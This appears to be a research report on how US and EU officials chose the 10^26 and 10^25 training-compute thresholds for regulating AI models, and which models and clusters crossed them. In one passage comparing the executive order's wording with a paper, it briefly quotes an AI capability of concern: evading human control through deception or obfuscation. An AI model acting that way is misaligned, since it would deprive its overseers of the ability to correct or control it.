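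Most developers do not publish how they divide their compute between the stages of training, so outsiders cannot make this correction for actual models. Providers also have some leeway, because the guidelines let them use any estimation method as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30%. A provider could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that had used 1.1 × 10^25.

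## How did US officials justify 10^26?

The Biden administration published very little about why it chose 10^26. The most direct explanation came from an unnamed official at a virtual briefing before the order's release. The official said the threshold was meant to exclude current models, but that the next generation of leading models would probably cross it.

Paul Scharre, executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, attended the briefing and described the remark to *Time*. Henshall (2023) reported his account in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order. This seems to be the first published report of the remark, since Morrison Foerster repeated it later that month and credited *Time*. The official's exact words and role in choosing the number are not public.

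The explanation fits what outsiders knew at the time. Henshall cited Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute and its finding that the compute used to train AI models had doubled every six months for a decade. At that rate, compute would grow fivefold, from GPT-4's level to 10^26, in about 14 months. Counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a model at the threshold would be expected around May 2024. "The next generation" was therefore a reasonable guess, although no one could predict from the trend when a particular company would train its next model.

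A White House spokesperson described the rule more broadly to *MIT Technology Review*, which reported that it would apply to "all future commercial AI models in the US". Taken literally, that would include models trained with far less than 10^26 operations, which the order's interim conditions left out.

### An earlier proposal for 10^26

Three months before the order, the research paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold for regulating advanced models. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They discussed much heavier regulation than the order later imposed, including safety standards and possibly licences for developers.

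Their argument for a compute threshold starts with their aim of regulating broadly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, for example by enabling a non-expert to make a biological weapon. They wrote that no broadly capable model to date appeared to have such capabilities, so the rules would have to deal with models that did not exist yet.

The definition of a regulated model was meant to depend on things developers can plan, such as data, algorithms and compute, rather than on tests of the finished model. But there was no rigorous way to tell in advance whether a planned model would be dangerous. Researchers could predict fairly well how a model's errors in predicting text would fall as compute grew, but particular abilities could still improve or appear unexpectedly.

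Compute was correlated with the breadth and depth of a model's capabilities, and so probably with the chance that some of those capabilities were dangerous. One simple option was to treat every foundation model trained with more than some amount of compute, such as 10^26 FLOP, as potentially dangerous. Such a threshold would be objective, and because compute is expensive, the developers it affected could probably afford to comply.

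This argument supports having a threshold, but it would support 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 equally well. Anderljung and colleagues offered 10^26 only as an example and wrote that they had no definite recommendation.

They also used the same figure for an exemption. They thought any definition would probably cover too many models, so regulators should clearly exempt those with no reasonable probability of being dangerous. At first, these might be all models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. They estimated that reaching that figure would cost about $100 million or more in compute alone, so the exemption would protect academics and small companies.

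The exemption requires stronger evidence than the threshold does, because it assumes that models below the threshold are almost certainly safe, whereas the threshold assumes only that models above it might be dangerous. The exemption would have covered a model trained with three or four times as much compute as GPT-4, although nobody had tested such a model.

The paper acknowledged two other problems with a fixed number:

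- As algorithms improve, developers can get dangerous capabilities with less compute. The authors suggested a threshold that falls over time, by a formula based on new models' benchmark results.
- Someone could download an open model trained with slightly less than the threshold and train it further. The authors suggested minimal requirements for releasing open models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

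The order's interim conditions included neither of these.

Another option in the paper was to regulate only models likely to be more capable than the best model already shown to be safe. This would exempt more models as testing progressed, but comparing a planned model with a tested one is hard because better algorithms or data can make up for less compute. Some of the authors preferred to regulate any attempt to exceed existing capabilities, which regulators might identify by looking for models that use more compute than those already deployed. Of the paper's options, this last one is closest to the official's explanation.

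#### Did the order take its number from the paper?

The order resembles the paper in more than the number, since its three examples of dangerous capabilities all appear in the paper in similar words. For example, the paper describes evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation", and the order has the same phrase with "or" in place of "and". The drafters of the order probably knew the paper or used a common source.

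It is still an inference that the number itself came from the paper, because neither the order nor the reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 cites the paper. Officials looking for a round number above GPT-4's training compute could also have chosen 10^26 independently, since it is the next power of ten.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

The White House had focused on future models before the order. On 21 July 2023, it announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies' promises included internal and external security testing of their AI systems before release.

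Like the order, the promises about particular models in these commitments left out existing ones. They applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. The text named GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023) pointed out three days after the announcement that the commitments did not apply to released models no more capable than GPT-4.

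The commitments covered models more powerful overall than those available in July 2023, whereas the order set a fixed compute threshold. If a company trained a better model than GPT-4 with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, its voluntary commitments would apply to the model but the order's reporting requirement would not.

Several leading models of 2024 were probably in this position. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told the Washington AI Network (2024) in June that companies had published lengthy reports on their testing of major systems, citing Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude. Epoch estimates that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

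### Why require reports on untested models?

Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, also attended the briefing before the order's release. She told Henshall that the order's "basic philosophy" was to demand more information, because a few companies were building very sophisticated systems while telling the government that they did not know what the systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous.

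On this view, 10^26 only had to be above the training compute of models people already had experience with, whether or not models became dangerous at that point. Reporting also burdens a company much less than a ban or a licensing requirement, so the government could justify it with weaker evidence. If a model turned out to be harmless, the company would have done some extra paperwork and disclosed some sensitive information.

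Buchanan similarly told the Washington AI Network that the administration was using the Defense Production Act to make sure companies did their safety tests, and that the order "doesn't limit what they can develop". Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, went further on CNBC the day after the signing, saying that companies would have to disclose their precautions so that her department could judge whether they were sufficient. But the order did not specify what would happen if the department found them insufficient, and Toner called the consequences of a failed test "totally unclear".

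In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan recalled that research on scaling laws and the release of GPT-3 in 2020 had convinced him and several colleagues that computing power was central to AI progress. After joining the White House in 2021, they first acted on this belief by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. This belief explains why the order used compute as its measure, but not why it set the threshold at 10^26.

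Scharre called compute a "crude proxy" for capabilities, which were policymakers' real concern. But he also said that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to require reporting. The US government has since tried to measure one kind of capability directly. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), an order Trump signed that year instructs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies can use such a benchmark only once there is a model to test.

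### The Commerce Department's reasoning

On 26 January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began a mandatory survey of companies that it believed were developing or planning dual-use foundation models. That September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer its questions.

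Because the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, the bureau justified it by the needs of national defence. It wanted to know

- how many US companies were developing such models, so that the government could ensure that defence manufacturers had access to them;
- whether the models were reliable enough for military uses, in which accidents could injure or kill people;
- whether companies had protected them against cyberattacks;
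- whether they had dangerous capabilities that foreign adversaries or other hostile groups could use, for example to develop weapons.

These are reasons for collecting information about powerful models in general, and they would apply just as well to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

The bureau took the 10^26 threshold from the order, proposed no change to it, and invited comments. It did propose raising the minimum network speed for computing clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and that training includes fine-tuning.

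The bureau discussed how high the threshold was only in a section on the burden for small businesses, where it wrote that the figure "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing the count of large models by Rahman, Owen and You. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. Almost a year after the order, officials were still describing 10^26 by comparing it with existing models, this time to show that the rule would affect few companies.

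The bureau expected the number of affected companies to grow as AI developed, but added that updates to the technical conditions might limit the increase. This suggests that it was considering raising the threshold, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering it as algorithms improved. The government would have to raise the threshold as training runs grew if it wanted to track only the few companies with the largest runs, but lower it to keep covering every model with a certain level of capability as developers learned to reach that level with less compute.

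Officials never published a risk analysis linking 10^26 to a particular danger. Biden came closest to naming one in a message to Congress, the White House's *House Document 118-75*, which justified the reporting rules for cloud companies by the risk that foreigners would use US computing services to train models for malicious cyber activity. That explains why the government wanted the information, but not why the risk would begin at 10^26. The order also used one general figure for both cyberattacks and chemical weapons, although there is no obvious reason why models would become able to help with both at the same amount of compute.

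### Supporters and critics

By September 2024, the number had become part of a second dispute. California's legislature had passed Senate Bill 1047, which would impose stricter requirements on models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to build, and the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, an Associated Press report from that month, collected opinions on both the bill and the order. (This copy mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second, which would be a million times the order's speed threshold for clusters.)

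Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored the bill, defended 10^26 as a clear way to exclude models that, on the evidence then available, could not cause critical harm. He wrote that developers had tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities and that the bill would not cover those models. *Frontier AI Regulation* had used the same argument for its exemption, but there was more evidence for it by the time Wiener wrote, because developers had released models trained with more compute than GPT-4. There was still no public evidence about models just below 10^26.

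Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, called the number "sort of the best thing we have". He accepted that thresholds did not capture exactly what regulators wanted, but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

The federal order required reporting and did not limit training compute. The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would take new respondents about 5,000 hours a year in total, roughly the work of two or three full-time employees. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected to any limit on "how much math you're allowed to do", and asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 operations. He also worried about the cost to start-ups, a concern that applies more to the California bill, which had stricter requirements.

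Sara Hooker, who led the AI company Cohere's nonprofit research division, made a more technical criticism in a July 2024 paper. She argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute thresholds as a proxy for risk, and called them shortsighted. She had been one of 24 people listed as authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, although being listed did not mean endorsing everything in it. Her criticism is compatible with the evidence that more compute generally produces more capable models, because that evidence does not show how capable a model must be to become dangerous, or how much compute it takes to reach that level.

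Other critics worried that the threshold would miss important models. Yacine Jernite, who led policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, told the Associated Press that people had adopted the measure in good faith but that it was already becoming obsolete. Developers were achieving more with smaller models, and a widely used product could do more harm than an experimental model trained with more compute.

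In Henshall's article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had warned, as Morrison Foerster did, that companies might stay just under the threshold, especially if reporting could expose their trade secrets. The Commerce Department's proposal partly addressed this concern by promising to keep everything companies submitted confidential.

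## How did EU lawmakers arrive at 10^25?

On 28 November 2023, less than two weeks before the political agreement on the AI Act, the EU's draft set the same threshold as the US order, 10^26. By 7 December the figure was 10^25. The European Commission has since explained that the threshold should single out the most advanced models, but there seems to be no public account of why the negotiators lowered it tenfold.

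### From no rule to rules for every model

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI systems according to their use, and the developer of a model inside someone else's system only had to cooperate with that system's provider. In *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written soon after the December 2023 agreement, Kutterer attributes this to the technology of the time, when the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models for specific tasks, such as classifying images.

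The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council, moved slowly. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months, and that country drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia's draft explicitly excluded general-purpose AI in late 2021. In 2022 France added a title that extended some duties for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems. The Council adopted its negotiating position under the Czech presidency on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That position left the details of the duties to later legislation, and developers could avoid them by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

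The European Parliament took longer, which gave it time to respond to ChatGPT. Article 28b of its position of 14 June 2023 set duties for every provider of a "foundation model", roughly what the final Act calls a general-purpose AI model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a think tank's memo on the costs of these duties, reproduces the text. A provider would have had to

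- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, for example with the help of independent experts;
- check its data sources for suitability and possible biases;
- make the model appropriately predictable, safe and secure throughout its life;
- write technical documentation, set up a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

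Compute played no part in this, so a start-up's small model would have had the same duties as GPT-4.

### How compute entered the negotiations

The Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate laws in closed meetings called trilogues. The third trilogue on the AI Act took place on 2 and 3 October 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish presidency wrote two weeks later. Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023), which relied on a newsletter's summary of press reports, says that the Commission orally suggested a two-tier approach at that meeting, with basic duties for foundation models and additional duties, such as evaluations or external audits, for an upper tier.

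For the next trilogue, on 24 October, the Spanish presidency proposed three tiers. An industry statement of that day, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), describes them:

- all foundation models, with some transparency requirements;
- "very capable" foundation models, defined by their training compute, with additional requirements;
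- widely used general-purpose systems, defined by their number of registered business or private users.

People familiar with the talks said the negotiators wanted to address concerns about powerful language models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups, according to Gulf News.

Kutterer writes that compute entered the debate late. She credits the idea to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and points to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the July 2023 paper that suggested 10^26 as an example threshold. RCG, a group concerned with global catastrophic risks, cited the same paper when it urged negotiators to define "frontier models" initially by compute and to regulate them more strictly.

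In a joint statement, the European AI Forum and three German developers, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, rejected the definition of "very capable" models because it would need constant updating and would be easy to circumvent. They also argued that compute did not correlate with capabilities, a claim that contradicts the research on scaling laws.

Google made a more careful argument in a lobbying paper that month, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). The company accepted that larger models were generally more capable, but only if their architecture, training algorithm and data stayed the same. Developers kept changing all three, and small models such as Mistral 7B were already performing surprisingly well. Google wanted to classify models by testing what they could do, much as regulators crash-test cars instead of inspecting how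 the manufacturer built them.

Google also acknowledged that such tests were not yet commonly established, which made it hard to base a law on them when negotiators hoped to finish within weeks. The final Act combines the two ideas by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

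An agreement on tiers seemed close after the October meeting. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) noted that the Parliament had dropped its plan to apply the same rules to all foundation models, and that the stricter duties would mainly affect leading developers, most of them outside Europe.

In the second week of November, France and Germany asked for the planned rules for foundation models to be withdrawn, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told the privacy association IAPP that when he left the room, he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance of passing.

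Italy joined France and Germany in a joint paper. The three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report in Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets describing their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs. A European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would have some leeway before facing sanctions. The Act would concentrate on general-purpose systems and their uses. For example, the rules would cover OpenAI's ChatGPT app but not the underlying model, GPT-4, according to Fortune (2023).

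Under this position, the Act would not regulate models, so it would not need a compute threshold to sort them into tiers.

### From 10^26 to 10^25

The Spanish presidency kept the tiers and tried to make them acceptable by reducing the duties. In another Council of the European Union note with the same title, dated 28 November, it proposed "only very limited obligations" and codes of practice. The attached draft defined high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, as the final Act does. Under the draft, a model was presumed to have such capabilities if its training compute exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

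The presidency probably took this figure from the US order, which Biden had signed four weeks earlier. The draft's definition of a floating-point operation matches the order's nearly word for word, so the drafters almost certainly had the order at hand.

The final trilogue began on 6 December. Kutterer based her analysis on a leaked compromise text that the presidency distributed the next day, in which the figure was 10^25. Several other provisions had changed as well:

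| | Presidency draft of 28 November | December agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that creates the presumption | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Creates a presumption of significant market impact, which is enough for the upper tier | One of several criteria that the Commission considers |
| Duty to evaluate the model | Every provider of a general-purpose model | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
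| How the Commission changes the figure | Implementing act, which gives the member states more influence | Delegated act |

The second row suggests a reason for the lower figure. Under the November draft, a model could enter the upper tier through its capabilities or its reach, so GPT-4 could have qualified through its business users even though its training compute was well below 10^26. Once the negotiators had reduced the number of users to one criterion among several, GPT-4 qualified automatically under a threshold of 10^25, whereas no model would have done so under 10^26. This is only an inference from the two texts, and the negotiators may have settled the threshold and the role of user numbers separately.

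#### The other figures under discussion

Kutterer reports that the negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26. Her source is a memo by The Future Society, which described the thresholds as "hotly debated" shortly before the final trilogue but did not say who had proposed which figure. A threshold of 10^21 would have been about a three-hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3, so it would have covered many models that nobody considered advanced in 2023.

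The Future Society also counted the private-sector models that the higher figures would capture:

- above 10^26, none;
- between 10^25 and 10^26, two, from OpenAI and, pending confirmation, Inflection AI;
- between 10^24 and 10^25, eight, from Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection AI, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The most advanced model at any given time has high-impact capabilities by definition, so a useful presumption should include it. In December 2023 that model was GPT-4, and The Future Society put its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold of 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4, while 10^24 would have included GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard, none of which matched GPT-4.

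10^25 is the only power of ten that fits the definition, but 1.5 × 10^25 would also have fit, so the choice partly reflects a preference for round numbers. The argument also depends on an estimate of GPT-4's compute that OpenAI had never confirmed.

On 9 December, Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here’s how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT* that experts thought GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically meet the 10^25 threshold. The law professor Philipp Hacker said Gemini might also meet it, along with "perhaps one or two other models". In his *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023), he called the threshold too high and asked the Commission to lower it to 10^24.

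Hacker relied partly on The Future Society, a think tank that had recommended stricter binding rules for models at 10^24 and above. It estimated that complying with even the Parliament's Article 28b would cost the developer of a 10^24 model only about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of a total investment of €61 million.

### The official explanation

Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, summarises the Commission's 11 December press conference about the agreement. Officials said they had chosen the compute criterion to include important generative AI models, but the negotiators had apparently not discussed whether it applied to existing ones. Companies would have to work this out themselves, because they were "best placed to make this assessment". The officials added that the rules "were not written with certain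 companies in mind".

It is hard to see how anyone could have known that 10^25 would include the leading models and 10^26 would not without comparing both figures with an estimate for at least one of those models. The Future Society had published such a comparison before the final trilogue, and in October people close to the talks had mentioned GPT-4 as a target of the tiered approach.

The officials may still have described the negotiations accurately. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, and Google had announced Gemini only on 6 December, the day the final trilogue began. The negotiators therefore could not have established whether either model exceeded the threshold, though the two companies could have. The negotiators may also have accepted a figure that their advisers had checked against particular models, without discussing those models themselves. In that case, they would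 not have decided GPT-4's legal status, but the figure would still have depended on the models that existed at the time.

The European Commission explained the threshold more fully in 2025, in a set of questions and answers titled *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. It wrote that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies develop. The Commission may raise or lower the figure, or add further thresholds, to keep singling out those models. This explanation gives the purpose in almost the same words as the Act's definition, but it does not include a calculation that leads to 10^25.

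Erben and colleagues were similarly cautious in their 2025 study for the Commission's own Joint Research Centre. They wrote that the figure was "likely established" for this purpose, which suggests they had no official record of the decision either.

#### The cost of reaching the threshold

The European Commission says that training a model at the threshold is estimated to cost tens of millions of euros. Other estimates differ widely because they include different expenses. The Future Society estimated €234 million, assuming that the developer buys its chips and other hardware and pays a year's salaries.

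In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calculated that 10^25 FLOP would take about 3.5 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, using 8-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed. If the developer rents the chips at $2 an hour, this would cost $6.9 million, or about $10 million with an allowance for faults and failed runs. A well-funded European start-up could afford to cross the threshold at the higher estimate.

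### Did the interests of European developers shape the threshold?

France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt domestic developers such as Mistral AI, according to IAPP. Fortune described the German government as an enthusiastic supporter of Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. It also reported that Mistral co-founder Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was leading the company's lobbying. The think tank CEPA wrote after the agreement that governments led by France had worried about whether Mistral and Aleph Alpha could compete.

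The threshold suited these companies at first, since none of the models The Future Society counted above 10^25 was European. But none of those between 10^24 and 10^25 was European either, so a threshold of 10^24 would also have spared the existing European models. Setting it at 10^25 left more room for future ones.

In February 2024, less than three months after the agreement, Mistral released Mistral Large, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. Clark also guessed that the model had exceeded it. If the negotiators chose 10^25 to keep Mistral out of the upper tier, they underestimated how quickly the company's training compute would grow.

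The change from 10^26 to 10^25 is better evidence that these companies did not determine the figure. Just before a meeting of the member states' ambassadors on 1 December, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The presidency's figure was then 10^26. A government trying to use the threshold to protect its developers would have wanted to keep that figure or raise it, but the negotiators lowered it.

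European developers did benefit from other changes made in the same days. The November draft would have required Mistral and Aleph Alpha to evaluate all their general-purpose models by standardised methods. It would also have put any of their models with 10,000 business users in the upper tier, unless they could show that the model posed no systemic risk. The December agreement dropped the evaluation requirement for models outside the upper tier and let the Commission decide whether a model with that many business users belonged in it. A European company whose models were well below 10^25 was therefore better off than under the draft, despite the lower threshold.

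The three governments' resistance thus probably influenced the duties more than the figure, though it may have stopped the figure from falling further. According to CEPA, members of the Parliament wanted strict limits, and some may have pushed for 10^24 or less. The public drafts do not record which figure the Parliament asked for.

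## Did the US threshold apply to any model while it was in force?

Researchers have not identified any general-purpose model that was released while Executive Order 14110 was in force and trained with more than 10^26 operations. The criticism that the US threshold applied to almost no one is therefore accurate for released models. But the order also covered planned and ongoing training, large computing clusters and biological models. At least one training run, one cluster and one biological model from those fifteen months probably exceeded its limits.

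### Models released under the order

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have reached 10^26 operations. The order stayed in force for another six months, and Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 covers most of the models released in that time. Only two of the 33 models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. xAI released Grok-3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May.

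The list does not completely rule out an earlier case. For eight of the 33 models, Epoch had too little evidence to give a figure and said only that they probably exceeded 10^25. Three of the eight appeared before the revocation: OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and two video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably built o1 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, which it puts at 3.8 × 10^25. If the base was GPT-4o itself, OpenAI would have had to use another 6.2 × 10^25 operations on o1 to reach the threshold, well over the amount used to train GPT-4o. That seems unlikely for 2024, though only OpenAI knows how much compute o1 took.

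### Grok-3's training run

The release date does not settle whether the order applied to Grok-3, because the reporting duty began with the planning of a run.

xAI trained Grok-3 on Colossus, a cluster in Tennessee. Fortune (2024) reported that the company had brought it online over the Labor Day weekend, at the start of September 2024, with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would sustain

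100,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

At that speed it would perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days and 4.6 × 10^26 in about 134 days. If xAI started training as soon as the cluster was ready, the run crossed the US threshold around the start of October 2024 and ended in mid-January 2025.

Musk's statements fit this timetable. In early January 2025 he announced that pre-training was complete and had taken ten times as much compute as Grok-2, according to Shilov's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*. That is lower than xAI's other figure of about fifteen times, but it still puts Grok-3 above 2 × 10^26 if Grok-2 used more compute than GPT-4, as xAI said.

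Grok-3 almost certainly crossed the threshold while the order was in force, although the run could have started later than September. If xAI had still been below 10^26 on the day of the revocation, it would have had to perform another 3.6 × 10^26 operations in 28 days to reach Epoch's estimate by the release date. That is about 1.5 × 10^20 operations per second, one and a half times the theoretical 16-bit maximum of 100,000 H100s. Shilov reported plans to expand Colossus to 200,000 chips, but even that many would have needed about 75% utilisation, far above the usual range.

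The public does not know whether xAI reported the run. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence.

The largest known training run of the period, Grok-3, began after the Commerce Department's mandatory survey and ended before there was a permanent rule. The department had sent the survey to developers in January 2024. Musk wrote that xAI had built Colossus in 122 days, which means that work began around May. Under the quarterly schedule that the department later proposed in the Federal Register, a notice due on 15 July 2024 would have included any run planned before 15 January 2025, and so Grok-3. But the department proposed the rule only in September, after Colossus was running, and had not made it final when Trump revoked the order. Companies may have had a duty to update their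 survey answers in the meantime, but the proposal does not describe one.

Evidence about other large runs is weaker. Epoch thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train Claude Opus 4, a range that includes the threshold, and Anthropic has not published the dates of the run. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released ten days after Grok-3, is estimated to have used 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Companies must also have been planning larger runs by January 2025. Under the proposed rule, the notice due on 15 January, five days before the revocation, would have covered plans up to mid-July.

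### What companies told the government

Companies did report to the government under the order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a January fact sheet, said that developers of the most powerful systems now had to share safety test results and other vital information. Nine months later, the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) said that these companies had notified the department of their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large computing clusters they possessed.

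The announcement gave no names or numbers and did not say whether any of the models exceeded 10^26. The red-team results are puzzling because a company can only test a model that exists, and no model then on the market is known to have reached the threshold. The companies may have reported tests of unreleased models, the survey may have covered models below the threshold, or some developers may have volunteered more than they had to. In any of these cases, the government learned something about leading models through the order, even though hardly any model met the order's compute condition.

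A month earlier, the department had estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The estimate combined models and clusters, so a company could be counted without having trained a large model. The lower end is odd, since the department should have been able to tell from the survey answers whether the true number was zero. Officials may have wanted to keep the answers confidential, or they may have been unsure how to apply the conditions to the answers.

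#### The cluster condition

Colossus shows how much such details could matter. Morrison Foerster converted the order's cluster limit of 10^20 operations per second into about 50,000 H100s, which implies 2 × 10^15 operations per second per chip. At 16-bit precision, an H100 reaches that speed only with "sparsity", a technique that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the chip's theoretical speed. Developers seldom use sparsity to train large models, and the proposed rule excluded it.

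Without sparsity, 100,000 H100s can theoretically perform at most 9.9 × 10^19 16-bit operations per second, about 1% below the limit. With 8-bit numbers, which developers can also use for training, the maximum is about twice the limit. Neither the order nor the proposal specified a precision, but both referred to a theoretical maximum and counted integer as well as floating-point operations. The more natural reading is therefore that the higher figure applies, in which case xAI had to report Colossus once it possessed the cluster.

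Fortune described Colossus as larger than any other single AI cluster. Under the 16-bit reading, perhaps no cluster would have met the condition at that point in 2024. With 8-bit numbers, about 50,000 H100s would have been enough, the same number Morrison Foerster had calculated by a different method.

### The biological threshold

The order's second compute threshold, 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, was not empty even on the day Biden signed it. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above it, xTrimoPGLM-100B, which learned from the sequences of amino acids that make up proteins. It has 100 billion parameters and trained on about one trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

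6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

or six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of it. Compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so several developers could have expected to cross within a year or two.

But xTrimoPGLM-100B is a poor example of how the order applied, because researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it between January and June 2023, before the order existed. The proposed rule for larger models and clusters applied only to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and people in the United States. A rule for biological models would probably have had the same limits.

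A better example is ESM3, a protein model from the US start-up EvolutionaryScale, released in June 2024, eight months after the order was issued. Biohub's *ESM3*, the developers' announcement, gives its training compute as more than 10^24 FLOP, at least ten times the order's 10^23 threshold for biological models. With 98 billion parameters, the model also met the size condition in the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

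The company's chief scientist, Alex Rives, said that it had been in touch with "the right people in the US government" about its plan, according to Tech Brew's *A new AI startup from ex-Meta researchers is creating proteins* (2024). Rives did not say that this was a report under the order. The company had also removed the model's ability to understand proteins related to viruses and had asked scientific experts to review the model. The government wanted to hear about precautions of this kind. ESM3 is the clearest known case of a finished model that exceeded one of the order's compute figures while the order was in force.

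The Commerce Department left biological models out of its proposed rule and said a separate survey would address them. It is therefore unclear how the department intended to treat a model like ESM3.

The word "primarily" also meant that the lower threshold could miss models trained only partly on biological data. Meta's Galactica-120B, a language model for science, used more than 10^23 operations and was trained partly on protein data, but most of its training data was of other kinds, so it probably fell outside the lower threshold. Epoch pointed out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could include all seven billion or so known protein sequences in its training data and still fall outside both thresholds. It might match or exceed the abilities of a smaller, purely biological model whose developer had to report.

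### Was the threshold supposed to be empty?

Defenders of 10^26 can reply that the government never meant to cover the models of 2023, as the official at the pre-release briefing had said. Heim and Koessler likewise described the order's thresholds as designed for future models. They considered models above the current frontier more important to include than those at or below it, because the dangerous abilities of such models would be the hardest to predict. They acknowledged that this approach can miss risky models at the existing frontier.

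They also thought that a reporting duty could change what companies did. The order did not require a developer to run red-team tests or secure its weights, but a developer that had to report on both would not want to appear irresponsible. This works best if companies know about the duty before they plan a large run. A reporting category with no models in it can therefore have some effect, although outsiders can't easily tell whether a company took more care because of the order.

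On this view, the threshold should be judged by whether the next generation of models crossed it, and that generation did. The growth trend at the time of the order pointed to a model at 10^26 around May 2024. Grok-3's training run probably reached that level about five months later, which is a small error for a forecast based on a trend across many companies.

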